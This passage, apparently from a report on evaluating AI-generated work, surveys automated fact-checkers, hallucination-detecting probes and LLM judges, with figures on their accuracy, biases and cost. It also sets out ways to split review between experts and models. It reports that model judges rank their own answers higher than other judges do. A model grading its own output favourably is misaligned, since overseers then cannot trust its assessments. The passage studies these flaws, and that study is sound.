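| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have done slightly better than the first four checkers. These four checkers rely on short extracts from search results, and Huang and colleagues found that they often label a claim unsupported when the search finds no matching passage.

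The published figures imply that SAFE caught about 80% of the unsupported claims but also rejected 59% of the supported ones. In a report with 180 sound claims and 20 false ones, the same rates would produce about 123 warnings, of which only 16 would be correct. An expert who followed up every warning would have to check more than half of the claims.

GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake. It is a research agent, a program that plans its own searches and combines what it finds, and Huang and colleagues adapted it to check claims. It accepted nearly all the supported claims but also more than three-quarters of the unsupported ones, because it often treated a document on the same topic as evidence. A larger search budget raised the cost from $0.18 to $0.28 a claim without improving accuracy.

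Reading the documents more closely helps. Huang and colleagues' checker, which generates detailed questions about each document it finds, beat SAFE by 27.5 points on this benchmark. Newer language models would probably improve the other checkers, but a better model cannot find the relevant sentence in a paper if it is given only a two-line extract.

Other evaluators avoid the search problem by checking a report only against the sources it cites. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare each claim with its cited source and label it as fully, partly or not supported. Reports from OpenAI's research tool contained about 109 pairs of claims and sources on average, and the source fully supported the claim in 71% of pairs, compared with 55% for Google's Gemini.

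Fan and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions until its scores were close to those of three human experts on 120 reports. They then measured the remaining gap on the same reports, so it would probably be larger on new ones. The method also skips any claim without a citation and cannot show whether the cited source is outdated or wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that the uncited claims are often those that combine information from several documents.

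### Detectors that flag words during writing

A fact-checker may need several searches for every claim, which is too slow to warn a reader while an answer is still appearing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that are fast enough to do this. The detectors focus on entities, meaning names, dates, quantities, citations and similar details.

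A language model calculates thousands of internal numbers for each token it processes. The simplest detector, a linear probe, multiplies these numbers by learned weights and converts the sum into a probability that the token belongs to a false entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. The probe requires almost no extra computing, but it doesn't consult any outside source, so it can only detect patterns inside the model that tend to accompany false details.

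#### Where the labels come from

To learn the weights, a detector needs many examples of true and false entities. Obeso and colleagues had language models write long, detailed answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it true or false. Entities counted as false if Claude could not find enough information about them. The main detectors learned from about 25,000 answers, including some short answers to trivia questions.

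People checked very few of these labels. One person independently looked up 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten passages from Wikipedia. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The researchers warn that real errors are probably harder to verify than errors in text based on Wikipedia.

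The instructions to Claude could also affect which errors the detectors learn to find. Obeso and colleagues asked Claude for details the model had clearly made up, not "errors due to small technicalities", and a limit with the wrong unit could easily look like a technicality.

#### How well the detectors work

The best detector for Llama 3.3, a large model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.90 on long answers, meaning it would score a randomly chosen false entity higher than a randomly chosen true one 90% of the time. An older method, which has the model continue the text several times and measures how much the meaning varies, reached 0.71. The detectors worked nearly as well on text from other models, so a developer would not need new labels for each model.

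Even with an AUC of 0.90, more than half of the detector's warnings can be wrong. When Obeso and colleagues allowed it to flag 10% of the true entities, it caught about 72% of the false ones. In an answer with 90 true entities and ten false ones, it would flag nine of the true ones and about seven of the false ones. These rates are also measured against Claude's labels, so the detector is penalised for correctly disagreeing with Claude and credited for repeating Claude's mistakes.

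Obeso and colleagues tried using a detector to stop a model whenever its answer to a factual question looked unreliable. Reducing false answers by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider the detectors too unreliable for practical use.

Errors about how real things are related are particularly hard to catch. A sentence can name a real scientist, a real academy and a real year and still be wrong about when the scientist joined the academy. The false limit in the well-water plan is this kind of error. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase containing such an error, so a detector might learn to flag some of them.

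#### A detector trained on mathematics

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a set of detectors called TokenHD on solutions to mathematical problems. TokenHD scores every token in a finished solution. It is much faster than asking a large model to find the mistakes because it does not need to write out any reasoning.

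The training labels came from four language models, which marked suspected errors in about 49,000 solutions. Min, Pang and colleagues combined the marks, giving more weight to the models whose marks were closer to the reference labels. For the test questions, they used labels from two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3.

Human raters gave the quality of the labels an average of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science, and 4.55 for computer code. Min, Pang and colleagues do not give the number of samples. The raters had help from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and judged existing labels instead of making their own. They may have overlooked the same mistakes as the models, so their ratings are weaker evidence than an independent check of the same size.

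On flawed solutions, the largest TokenHD detector had an F1 of 63.6% to 68.9% across four math tests. GPT-5's marks scored 84% to 88% against the combined labels, which it had helped to produce. It scored below 100% because o3 did not always agree with it. On correct solutions, TokenHD left at least 95.8% of the tokens unmarked.

The detector did much worse outside its subject. On two tests of computer code, F1 fell to 49% and 41% for solutions by the same model, and to 22% and 28% for solutions by a different one. Adding code to the training data raised all four scores to between 57% and 74%. A detector for drinking-water plans would presumably need its own examples, which would be harder to make because a plan has no final answer to check. When a mathematical solution had the wrong final answer but the four models found no mistake in it, Min, Pang and colleagues knew the labels were incomplete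 and could discard them.

### What these tools would miss in the well-water plan

A good fact-checker could catch the false limit, but it would give the officer no reason to doubt the rest of the plan, whose faults are not false statements.

Neither a fact-checker nor a detector can flag an omission such as the missing advice to households. The ROUGE score would fall slightly if the reference included this advice, but it would fall in the same way if the plan gave the advice in different words.

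**Relevance.** The paragraph on the history of fertiliser would raise a fact-checker's score, just as it raises a human count of supported claims. Telling the checker to label irrelevant facts might not help, because a true statement about fertiliser is still related to nitrate.

**Feasibility.** A program that extracts claims will normally skip the instruction to store the samples for weeks. It would also miss the budget shortfall, because it does not add up costs or compare them with the officer's request.

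**Inferences across sources.** Suppose the plan claimed that testing every two months would be enough to catch a seasonal rise in nitrate. To judge this, a hydrologist might combine a study of how quickly nitrate moves through similar soil with the county's rainfall records and the depth of the wells. All of these sources could be online, but none might contain a sentence that supports or contradicts the claim. Whether or not the claim was true, a checker that compares extracts would probably reject it, and one that accepts documents on the same topic would probably pass it.

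Some claims can't be checked online. The plan might say that the officer can visit all 20 wells in two days. That depends on the roads, the distances and whether people are at home, and no website is likely to have the answer. The officer could find out by driving the route, but SAFE would probably label the claim unsupported, as it would an invented statistic.

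## Language models as judges in place of experts

An evaluator can ask an LLM judge to look for any kind of fault, including those a fact-checker skips. For the well-water plan, the evaluator could ask whether households learn what to do about a high result, or whether 240 tests fit the budget. The reliability of the answers depends on the model, the instructions, and how much of an expert's knowledge the rubric contains.

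### How an LLM judge works

The evaluator sends the judge a prompt, a block of text with everything it needs for the task. For the well-water plan, the prompt would contain:

- the health officer's request
- the plan
- the rubric, with a description of what earns each score
- the format of the reply, such as a number and a sentence of explanation

Some evaluators give the judge model a few examples that people have already scored. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on students' answers to university chemistry questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash decided whether each answer met each criterion. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions without examples and on 80.7% with five. In earlier work, a much smaller model trained on the human grades reached 86.8%.

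A language model judge can score a plan without a second one to compare it with, but it often misses the exact score. On four graded criteria for chatbot replies, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. A judge that compares two plans doesn't need a scale, but its choices can contradict each other. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured how often a judge preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

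An evaluator can ask the judge to score the whole rubric in one request or send a separate request for each criterion. Separate requests should stop a good impression on one criterion from raising the scores on others, and Rao and Callison-Burch use them by default. The seven-line rubric for the well-water plan would then take seven requests, or 21 with a panel of three judges.

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, for example by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. The evaluator can also choose to act when even one judge objects.

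### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from RAND, compared five ways of instructing a judge:

- **Plain rubric:** one call with the rubric that the experts used.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model first expands the rubric with detailed rules, examples and a description of an expert for the judge to imitate.
- **List of items:** a separate yes-or-no call for each item, with the results added up.
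- **Split criteria:** a model divides the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program adjusts their weights on practice answers.
- **Optimised prompt:** a program tries different wordings and keeps the one with the lowest error on practice answers.

They tested these methods on four sets of texts that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, 70 records of AI agents using a DNA supplier's ordering system, and several hundred chatbot replies to harmful requests. The error is the average gap between the judge's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. If the experts gave an answer 7 out of 10 and the judge gave it 8, the error would be 0.10. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

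| Method | Essays | Biology answers | Agent records | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | Not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 | Not tested |
| Split criteria | 0.136 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.235 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | 0.187 | Not tested | Not tested |

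The plain rubric had the lowest error on three sets and almost the lowest on the essays. Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimised prompts failed because the practice answers, which GPT-4.1 had written, were unlike the real ones. The extra detail in the rewritten rubrics may also have added noise.

The list of items helped some weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 with the plain rubric to 0.155 with the list. With the plain rubric, Haiku was less accurate than the non-experts, so GPT-4.1's success does not extend to every model.

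GPT-4.1 graded all 48 biology answers in 16 seconds for about $0.16. Each non-expert took about four hours and, at $60 an hour, cost $240, or 1,500 times as much.

#### Limits of the biology result

There were only three non-expert graders, all research assistants with no more than introductory university biology. The raw gap between them and GPT-4.1 was statistically significant, but it shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant when Dev and colleagues controlled for differences between individual graders. One or two weak graders may therefore explain much of the raw gap. On the essays, GPT-4.1 kept a significant lead of 0.030.

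The study also cannot show whether GPT-4.1 could replace a biologist. Dev and colleagues treated the average of three biologists' grades as the correct score, but no fourth biologist graded the answers for comparison. A fourth biologist's error might have been 0.05 or 0.15. The answers came from Mistral-7B, a small, weak model whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of a leading model.

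The biologists had also listed in advance up to 22 points that each answer should contain, so the grader mostly had to check whether each point was there. Similarly, a judge given the criterion "gives the limit as 10 mg/L as nitrogen" only has to compare two phrases. If the criterion is just "is accurate", the judge has to supply the limit itself and notice the unit.

The average error can be low despite a serious mistake, because every missed point counts equally in the average even though one failed step can ruin a plan.

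### Clinicians and LLM judges in Rwanda

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) gave judges a harder task, with one general rubric for every question. Rwandan community health workers wrote questions they might ask when treating a patient. Local clinicians and five language models answered them. Six other clinicians and five LLM judges then scored about 3,000 answers to 524 questions.

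The rubric had 11 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, including agreement with medical consensus, irrelevant content, likelihood of harm, and understanding of local conditions. Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. The judge models received the same rubric, four examples with human scores, and an instruction not to favour longer answers.

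A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. In the last column of the table, 1 means that the judge was as lenient as the clinicians overall, and higher numbers mean that it was more lenient.

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Odds of a higher score than the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 0.88 |
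| MedGemma, Google's medical model | 3 | Above 1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 5.81 |
| GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model | 0 | Above 1 |

GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on eight. If a health ministry required a minimum average score, whether a system passed could depend on which model judged it. Claude came closest overall, partly because its overly harsh scores on some criteria offset its overly lenient scores on others.

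#### Demographic bias and irrelevant content

No judge matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found bias in some. The clinicians may have been wrong about particular answers, but a judge that gives every answer a perfect score cannot help identify the biased ones. The judges did not have this problem on the related criterion of understanding local conditions.

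Every judge except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content, but not as lenient about omissions. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar imbalance when Gemini 3 Flash assessed the length of chatbot replies. It caught 70% of those that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A judge with this weakness might detect that the well-water plan has no advice for households but miss that the history of fertiliser is irrelevant.

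#### Kinyarwanda and cost

For 108 of the questions, the clinicians and judges read the answers in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The gap between the judge's scores and the clinicians' was wider than in English by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. It also seemed wider for Gemini, though that could be due to chance, and it was 0.13 points narrower for GPT-OSS. *BabelJudge* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges become less reliable in languages with little training data, but the narrower gap for GPT-OSS shows that the effect varies by model.

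The clinicians earned $9.17 for each answer they scored. Claude, the most expensive model judge, cost about 12 cents an answer in either language, or about 75 times less.

#### Why the result differs from HealthBench's

According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI found that its HealthBench grader matched physicians on all 34 criteria it tested. One likely reason for the difference is that HealthBench's physicians wrote yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, whereas a judge using the Rwandan rubric has to work out what the medical consensus is and whether an answer fits it. Williams and colleagues did not give the judges Rwandan treatment guidelines, and they acknowledge that the guidelines might have narrowed the gap.

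The two studies also used different models and statistics, so they do not prove that the rubric caused the difference in results. But the RAND result also suggests that judges do best when experts have already written down what a good answer to the particular question contains.

### Do panels help?

A panel that includes a harsh judge and a lenient one should come closer to the clinicians than either does alone. The gain was small in Rwanda, where the best panel matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. That panel gave Claude 45% of the weight, Gemini 38% and MedGemma 16%. A panel of all five judges with equal weights matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

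Williams and colleagues chose the best panel's weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so the panel would probably do slightly worse on new answers. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, weighting slightly raised the panel's agreement with people, from a kappa of 0.50 with equal weights to 0.55.

A panel of language models can be less accurate than its best member if the other members are weak. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash alone gave the correct label 60.4% of the time. A panel of Gemini, GPT-5.4 nano (51.0% alone) and Llama 3.1 8B (19.4% alone) was correct 57.1% of the time, because the two weaker models could outvote Gemini.

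Panels also do little to correct mistakes that their members share. If three judges each get 20% of claims wrong, a majority vote gets about 10% wrong when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% when they all make the same mistakes. The Rwandan figures suggest that models share many judgements. The average kappa was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians, and only 0.22 between a model and a clinician. Measured across each whole group, agreement was slightly higher among the clinicians (0.55) than among the models (0.50). On either measure, agreement among the models would be a poor substitute for checking them against people, as the subtitle of *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also argues.

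### Known biases

#### Length

Recent measurements of length bias differ. In Rwanda, an answer one standard deviation longer than average had 3.38 times the odds of a higher score from Gemini and 2.57 times from Claude. For GPT-5 and the clinicians, the figure was 1.20. Longer answers may deserve higher scores because they cover more, but Gemini and Claude favored length far more than the clinicians did, despite instructions not to.

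Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges comparing pairs of chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Jahan and colleagues found a moderate length bias when judges compared long answers. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. An evaluator needs to measure length bias on the task at hand, because a low figure for chatbot answers is weak evidence about the bias in judging medical advice or well-water plans.

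#### Order

To measure order bias, Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from this by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but GPT-5.4 deviated by 8.3 points and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points, but it and Qwen 3 8B each gave almost the same verdicts as before when Norman and colleagues ran the test again. Repeating a test cannot reveal a bias toward the first answer, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

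*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple way to keep the order of two answers from deciding a model judge's verdict. The evaluator runs every comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the cost, which matters much less for a model than for an expert.

#### A model's own answers

A model may score its own answer highly because it is biased or because the answer is good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. If the other seven judges ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias would be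 two places.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias remained when the judges had no rubric, and naming the models reduced it by only about 0.09 places. In a second test, which used simulated physician-patient conversations, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Familiar wording may explain some of this, but shared knowledge could have the same effect. A model that has learned the wrong unit for the nitrate limit may put the mistake in a plan and then, as a judge, accept it. Changing the plan's writing style would not help, but a judge from another developer might catch the error.

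The evidence for a wider preference for models from the same family is mixed:

- Williams and colleagues found that Gemini favoured its own family clearly (odds of 1.66) and GPT-5 slightly (1.23), while MedGemma was harsher on its own family (0.79).
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* tested three model families and found no significant preference after allowing for the quality of the answers.
- *CAREBench* found no strong pattern among leading models.

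These studies mostly concern related models, while Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, where one would expect a stronger effect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also warns that in simple comparisons, a preference for a model family can look like a real difference in quality.

Even a small preference on the grader's part could matter when scores are close. In OpenAI's published HealthBench Professional results, GPT-5.4 was the grader, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5. Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for favouritism, but Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work that found some even with these criteria.

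The Rwandan clinicians had a version of this bias too, favouring answers by other clinicians more strongly (2.65) than any model favoured answers from its own model family.

#### Appearance and spelling

Invented references and elaborate formatting can sway LLM judges as well as people, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). The paper says LLM judges also tend to overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is correct.

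Small spelling changes can also affect a model's verdict. Jahan and colleagues used a program to insert, delete or swap letters in important words while keeping the text readable. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred fell from 69% to roughly 62%.

### Building an evaluator from a few human ratings

A developer with a new product may have some user ratings but no rubric. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe a system that builds an evaluator from fewer than 100 ratings:

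1. A language model proposes criteria and turns them into 17 LLM judges.
2. The system adds existing metrics from a collection of 48 and narrows the list to those that seem relevant.
3. A statistical model gives each remaining measure a weight, so that the combined score predicts the human ratings as well as possible.
4. The system reports the weights, so the developer can see which qualities the raters seemed to value.

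Ryan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the evaluator's ranking of the outputs matches the raters' ranking. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.38 means the evaluator puts 69% of pairs of outputs in the same order as the raters. The table compares AutoMetrics with an ordinary LLM judge, both using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B.

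| Output | Ordinary LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics did better on all five tasks, but its rankings were still far from the human ones. Of the five tasks, travel planning is the most similar to the well-water plan, and its result depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o mini instead of Qwen, the correlation was −0.034, or practically zero. Only 72 travel plans had ratings, so the correlations for both models are uncertain.

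The ratings also limit what such an evaluator can do. Many of them record what users liked, and users may like a clear, confident plan that gives the wrong nitrate limit. A judge can therefore agree with popular preference and still be of little use for finding errors. Jahan and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict people's choices between long answers from nine scores, such as grammar and completeness. It was right 68% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o. Coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest positive weights, while factuality had a weight of only 0.05. An automated tool measured factuality, and its mistakes may have lowered that weight.

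### Judging plans and research ideas

Judging an untested idea is difficult for models as well as people. Li and Chen's judge often preferred untested rewrites of research ideas to the originals. The version of GPT-4.1 that beat Wen and colleagues' experts had the advantage of having learned from the results of past experiments. A judge tuned to agree with reviewers would probably repeat their mistakes, including assuming that experiments will work.

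Finished reports are easier to judge, but the verdict can still depend on which model is the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three AI research tools against rubrics written by experts. Both judges ranked the tools in the same order, but the lead of Google's tool over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. On critical analysis, where a reader would most want an expert's opinion, the judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria, about twice the rate for criteria about listing items or depth.

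For professional work in general, OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed with experts almost as often as they agreed with each other.

### What newer models change

Most of the studies above tested judges from 2024 and 2025. Norman and colleagues included models released up to April 2026 and compared them on two tests. In MT-Bench, the judge tries to match people's preferences between chatbot answers. In JudgeBench, it has to identify the objectively correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

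| Judge | Released | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 83.0% | 0.45 | 75.1% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |

In two years, the best judges' error rate on JudgeBench fell from about a third to about 4%. Their agreement with people's preferences barely changed, perhaps because people disagree about which answer is better, so no judge can match all of them.

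The MT-Bench results also show that raw agreement can overstate how well a judge matches people. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a kappa of only about 0.5. Part of that gap is probably because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

A newer judge might well have done better than GPT-4.1 on RAND's biology answers, or than GPT-5 in Rwanda, but better knowledge would not necessarily remove the biases. The models that favoured their own answers by 1.22 places were among the newest anyone had tested as judges. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

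### When the judge may be right and the reviewer wrong

LLM judges have advantages over the reviewers that most evaluators can afford. When Williams and colleagues ran the same judge three times, agreement between the runs averaged a kappa of 0.90. Fatigue does not affect an LLM judge, and it can apply all 11 criteria to 3,000 answers in the time a clinician needs for a few. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, found that they can often match or exceed the average agreement between clinicians. The judges did best when the criteria concerned something visible in the text.

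A model judge may also have knowledge that the available reviewers lack. The six clinicians in Rwanda were general practitioners with three to five years' experience. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), the study that produced their ratings, found that all five models' answers scored higher than local clinicians' answers on every criterion. Gemini 2 led local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on the five-point scale. Williams and colleagues therefore warn that a judge may sometimes be closer to the truth than the clinicians it disagrees with. Some of GPT-5's harsh scores could reflect real faults that the clinicians missed.

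In physics, GPT-6 Astra's disputed answers turned out to be right. But a model that can answer a question may still judge other answers badly. The models used as judges in the Rwandan study were among the strongest of 2025, and they still missed the demographic bias that clinicians saw.

When a model judge and clinicians disagree, measuring their agreement does not show which is right, so the evaluator needs evidence that does not depend on either. For the well-water plan, the evaluator could check a disputed limit against the EPA table, or a disputed testing schedule against a year of monthly results from a few of the wells.

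## Dividing the work between experts and machines

A developer with thousands of plans cannot check every disputed one against a year of well readings, so someone has to decide which plans the experts will read and which the judge can assess alone.

### Five ways to use expert time

Suppose a developer has 1,000 plans and an expert needs 30 minutes to review each one. The table lists five arrangements, ordered from the most expert time to the least. The numbers of plans and the 15 hours for the rubric are invented.

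| What the experts do | Expert hours | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 plans | 500 | Faults that the experts miss |
| Check a random sample of 200 | 100 | Faults in the other 800 plans |
| Check the 150 plans that the judge is least sure about | 75 | Faults in plans that the judge passed with confidence |
| Settle the 80 cases where two judges disagree | 40 | Faults that both judges miss |
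| Write the rubric, which a judge then applies | 15 | Faults that the rubric leaves out, and the judge's own mistakes |

The order can change. If the judge were unsure about 400 plans, for example, checking them would take twice as long as checking the random sample.

A random sample lets the developer estimate how many of the 800 unread plans are bad, which a selection of doubtful or disputed plans does not. But it doesn't help the people who receive those unread plans. Settling disputes can make the experts themselves more accurate, as it did for Huang and colleagues, but two judges that both overlook the unit of the nitrate limit won't disagree about it. If the experts only write the rubric and forget to include storage times, every plan that would spoil its samples could get a high score.

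### Sending experts the doubtful cases

To find the doubtful cases, the developer needs a measure of the judge's confidence. The developer can ask the judge for a probability along with its verdict, or run the judge several times and count how often it gives the same verdict.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, ran an LLM judge ten times on each of a set of students' science answers and kept a grade only if enough of the runs agreed. With two possible grades, a stricter threshold raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% but cut the share of answers graded from 98.2% to 85.6%. For every 1,000 answers, the stricter threshold sends another 126 to people, including about 60 that the judge had graded wrongly. Reviewing those 126 is a good use of a teacher's time, but about 160 wrong grades remain among the answers nobody rechecks. With five possible grades, the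 judge passed on nearly half of the answers and was still wrong on 36% of the rest.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, combined a model and people to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The model alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of non-experts recruited online was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, the people did better than the model (71.3% against 60.5%). Using their verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

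On the same figures, this approach would miss more than half of the model's mistakes. The model made about 236, of which about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences that people would review. No one would see the other 125 or so. Even perfect reviewers could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

#### Errors made with high confidence

Newer judges also make confident mistakes. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared judges on pairs of answers and recorded the probability each judge gave its own verdict. The table shows how many of each judge's wrong verdicts had a stated probability of at least 0.9. RewardBench covers general preferences between answers, and JudgeBench covers objective correctness. JEV is an inexpensive commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities.

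| Judge | Confident share of errors, RewardBench | Confident share of errors, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

A developer who used Gemini 3.1 Pro and sent experts only the verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would miss more than half of the model's errors on each test. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini are more accurate than JEV on JudgeBench, so a judge can be more accurate overall even if its confidence scores are a worse guide to its mistakes.

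A model's confidence can be a good guide to whether its verdict is right when the answer is visible in the text. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. But on 200 general answers with no reference text, JEV and two older OpenAI models were right only 54% to 56% of the time, although their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Model-written plans usually come without a reference text too, so the second result is more worrying for people who review them.

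#### Setting the threshold

An LLM judge's stated confidence can overstate how often people agree with its verdicts. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested a rule that used GPT-4's stated confidence unadjusted and accepted verdicts above 0.85, aiming for people to agree with at least 85% of them. On two of the four datasets, the rule missed this target in every run.

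The developer can instead set the threshold using outputs that experts have already labelled. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a method that works in three stages:

1. If the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold, the developer accepts the verdict.
2. If not, the judge searches the web and tries again, with a separate threshold for the new verdict.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict and flags the output for a person.

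The developer chooses the combination of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while keeping an upper limit on the error rate below a target. The limit allows for chance variation in the labelled sample. For example, if the judge made five mistakes in 100 accepted verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as 10.2% (at 95% confidence), so the developer could not promise a rate below 10%. With four mistakes, the upper limit would be 8.9%.

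Badshah and colleagues tested this on short factual questions with small judges, and took correct labels from answer keys. The guarantee holds only if new outputs resemble the labelled ones. It also limits only the average error rate among accepted verdicts, so if plans with a wrong storage time were rare, a judge could pass every one of them and still meet a 10% target.

Whatever the threshold, the experts therefore need to keep reading some outputs chosen at random, including ones that the judge passed with full confidence.

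### Testing whether a model can replace a reviewer

If several experts already review each plan, the developer might want to know whether a model could take the place of one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this. For plans that reviewers either pass or fail, it has five steps:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen plans, and so does the model.
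2. The evaluator sets one person aside, for example expert A. For each plan, the evaluator compares how many of the remaining experts agree with the model and how many agree with A.
3. The evaluator counts the plans on which the model matches the remaining experts at least as well as A does, and the plans on which A matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share of plans is higher than A's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost.
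5. The evaluator repeats this with each person set aside and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that, on 100 plans, expert A is closer to the other experts on 15, the model is closer on 10, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, A's share is 90% and the model's is 85%, a gap of 0.05. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding an allowance of 0.2 to the model's share when the reviewers are experts, because experts are expensive. With this allowance, the model clearly beats A (p = 0.002). With the 0.1 they suggest for crowdworkers, the evidence would be too weak to conclude that (p = 0.16).

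A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts. The allowance should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do, and 0.2 seems generous for plans that affect what babies drink.

The original study tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of human labels, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Results also varied within a single task, as all the models tried on images of skin lesions passed on colour but had trouble with shape. A developer should therefore test a model that judges well-water plans separately on costs, storage and advice to households.

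#### A version for larger groups of reviewers

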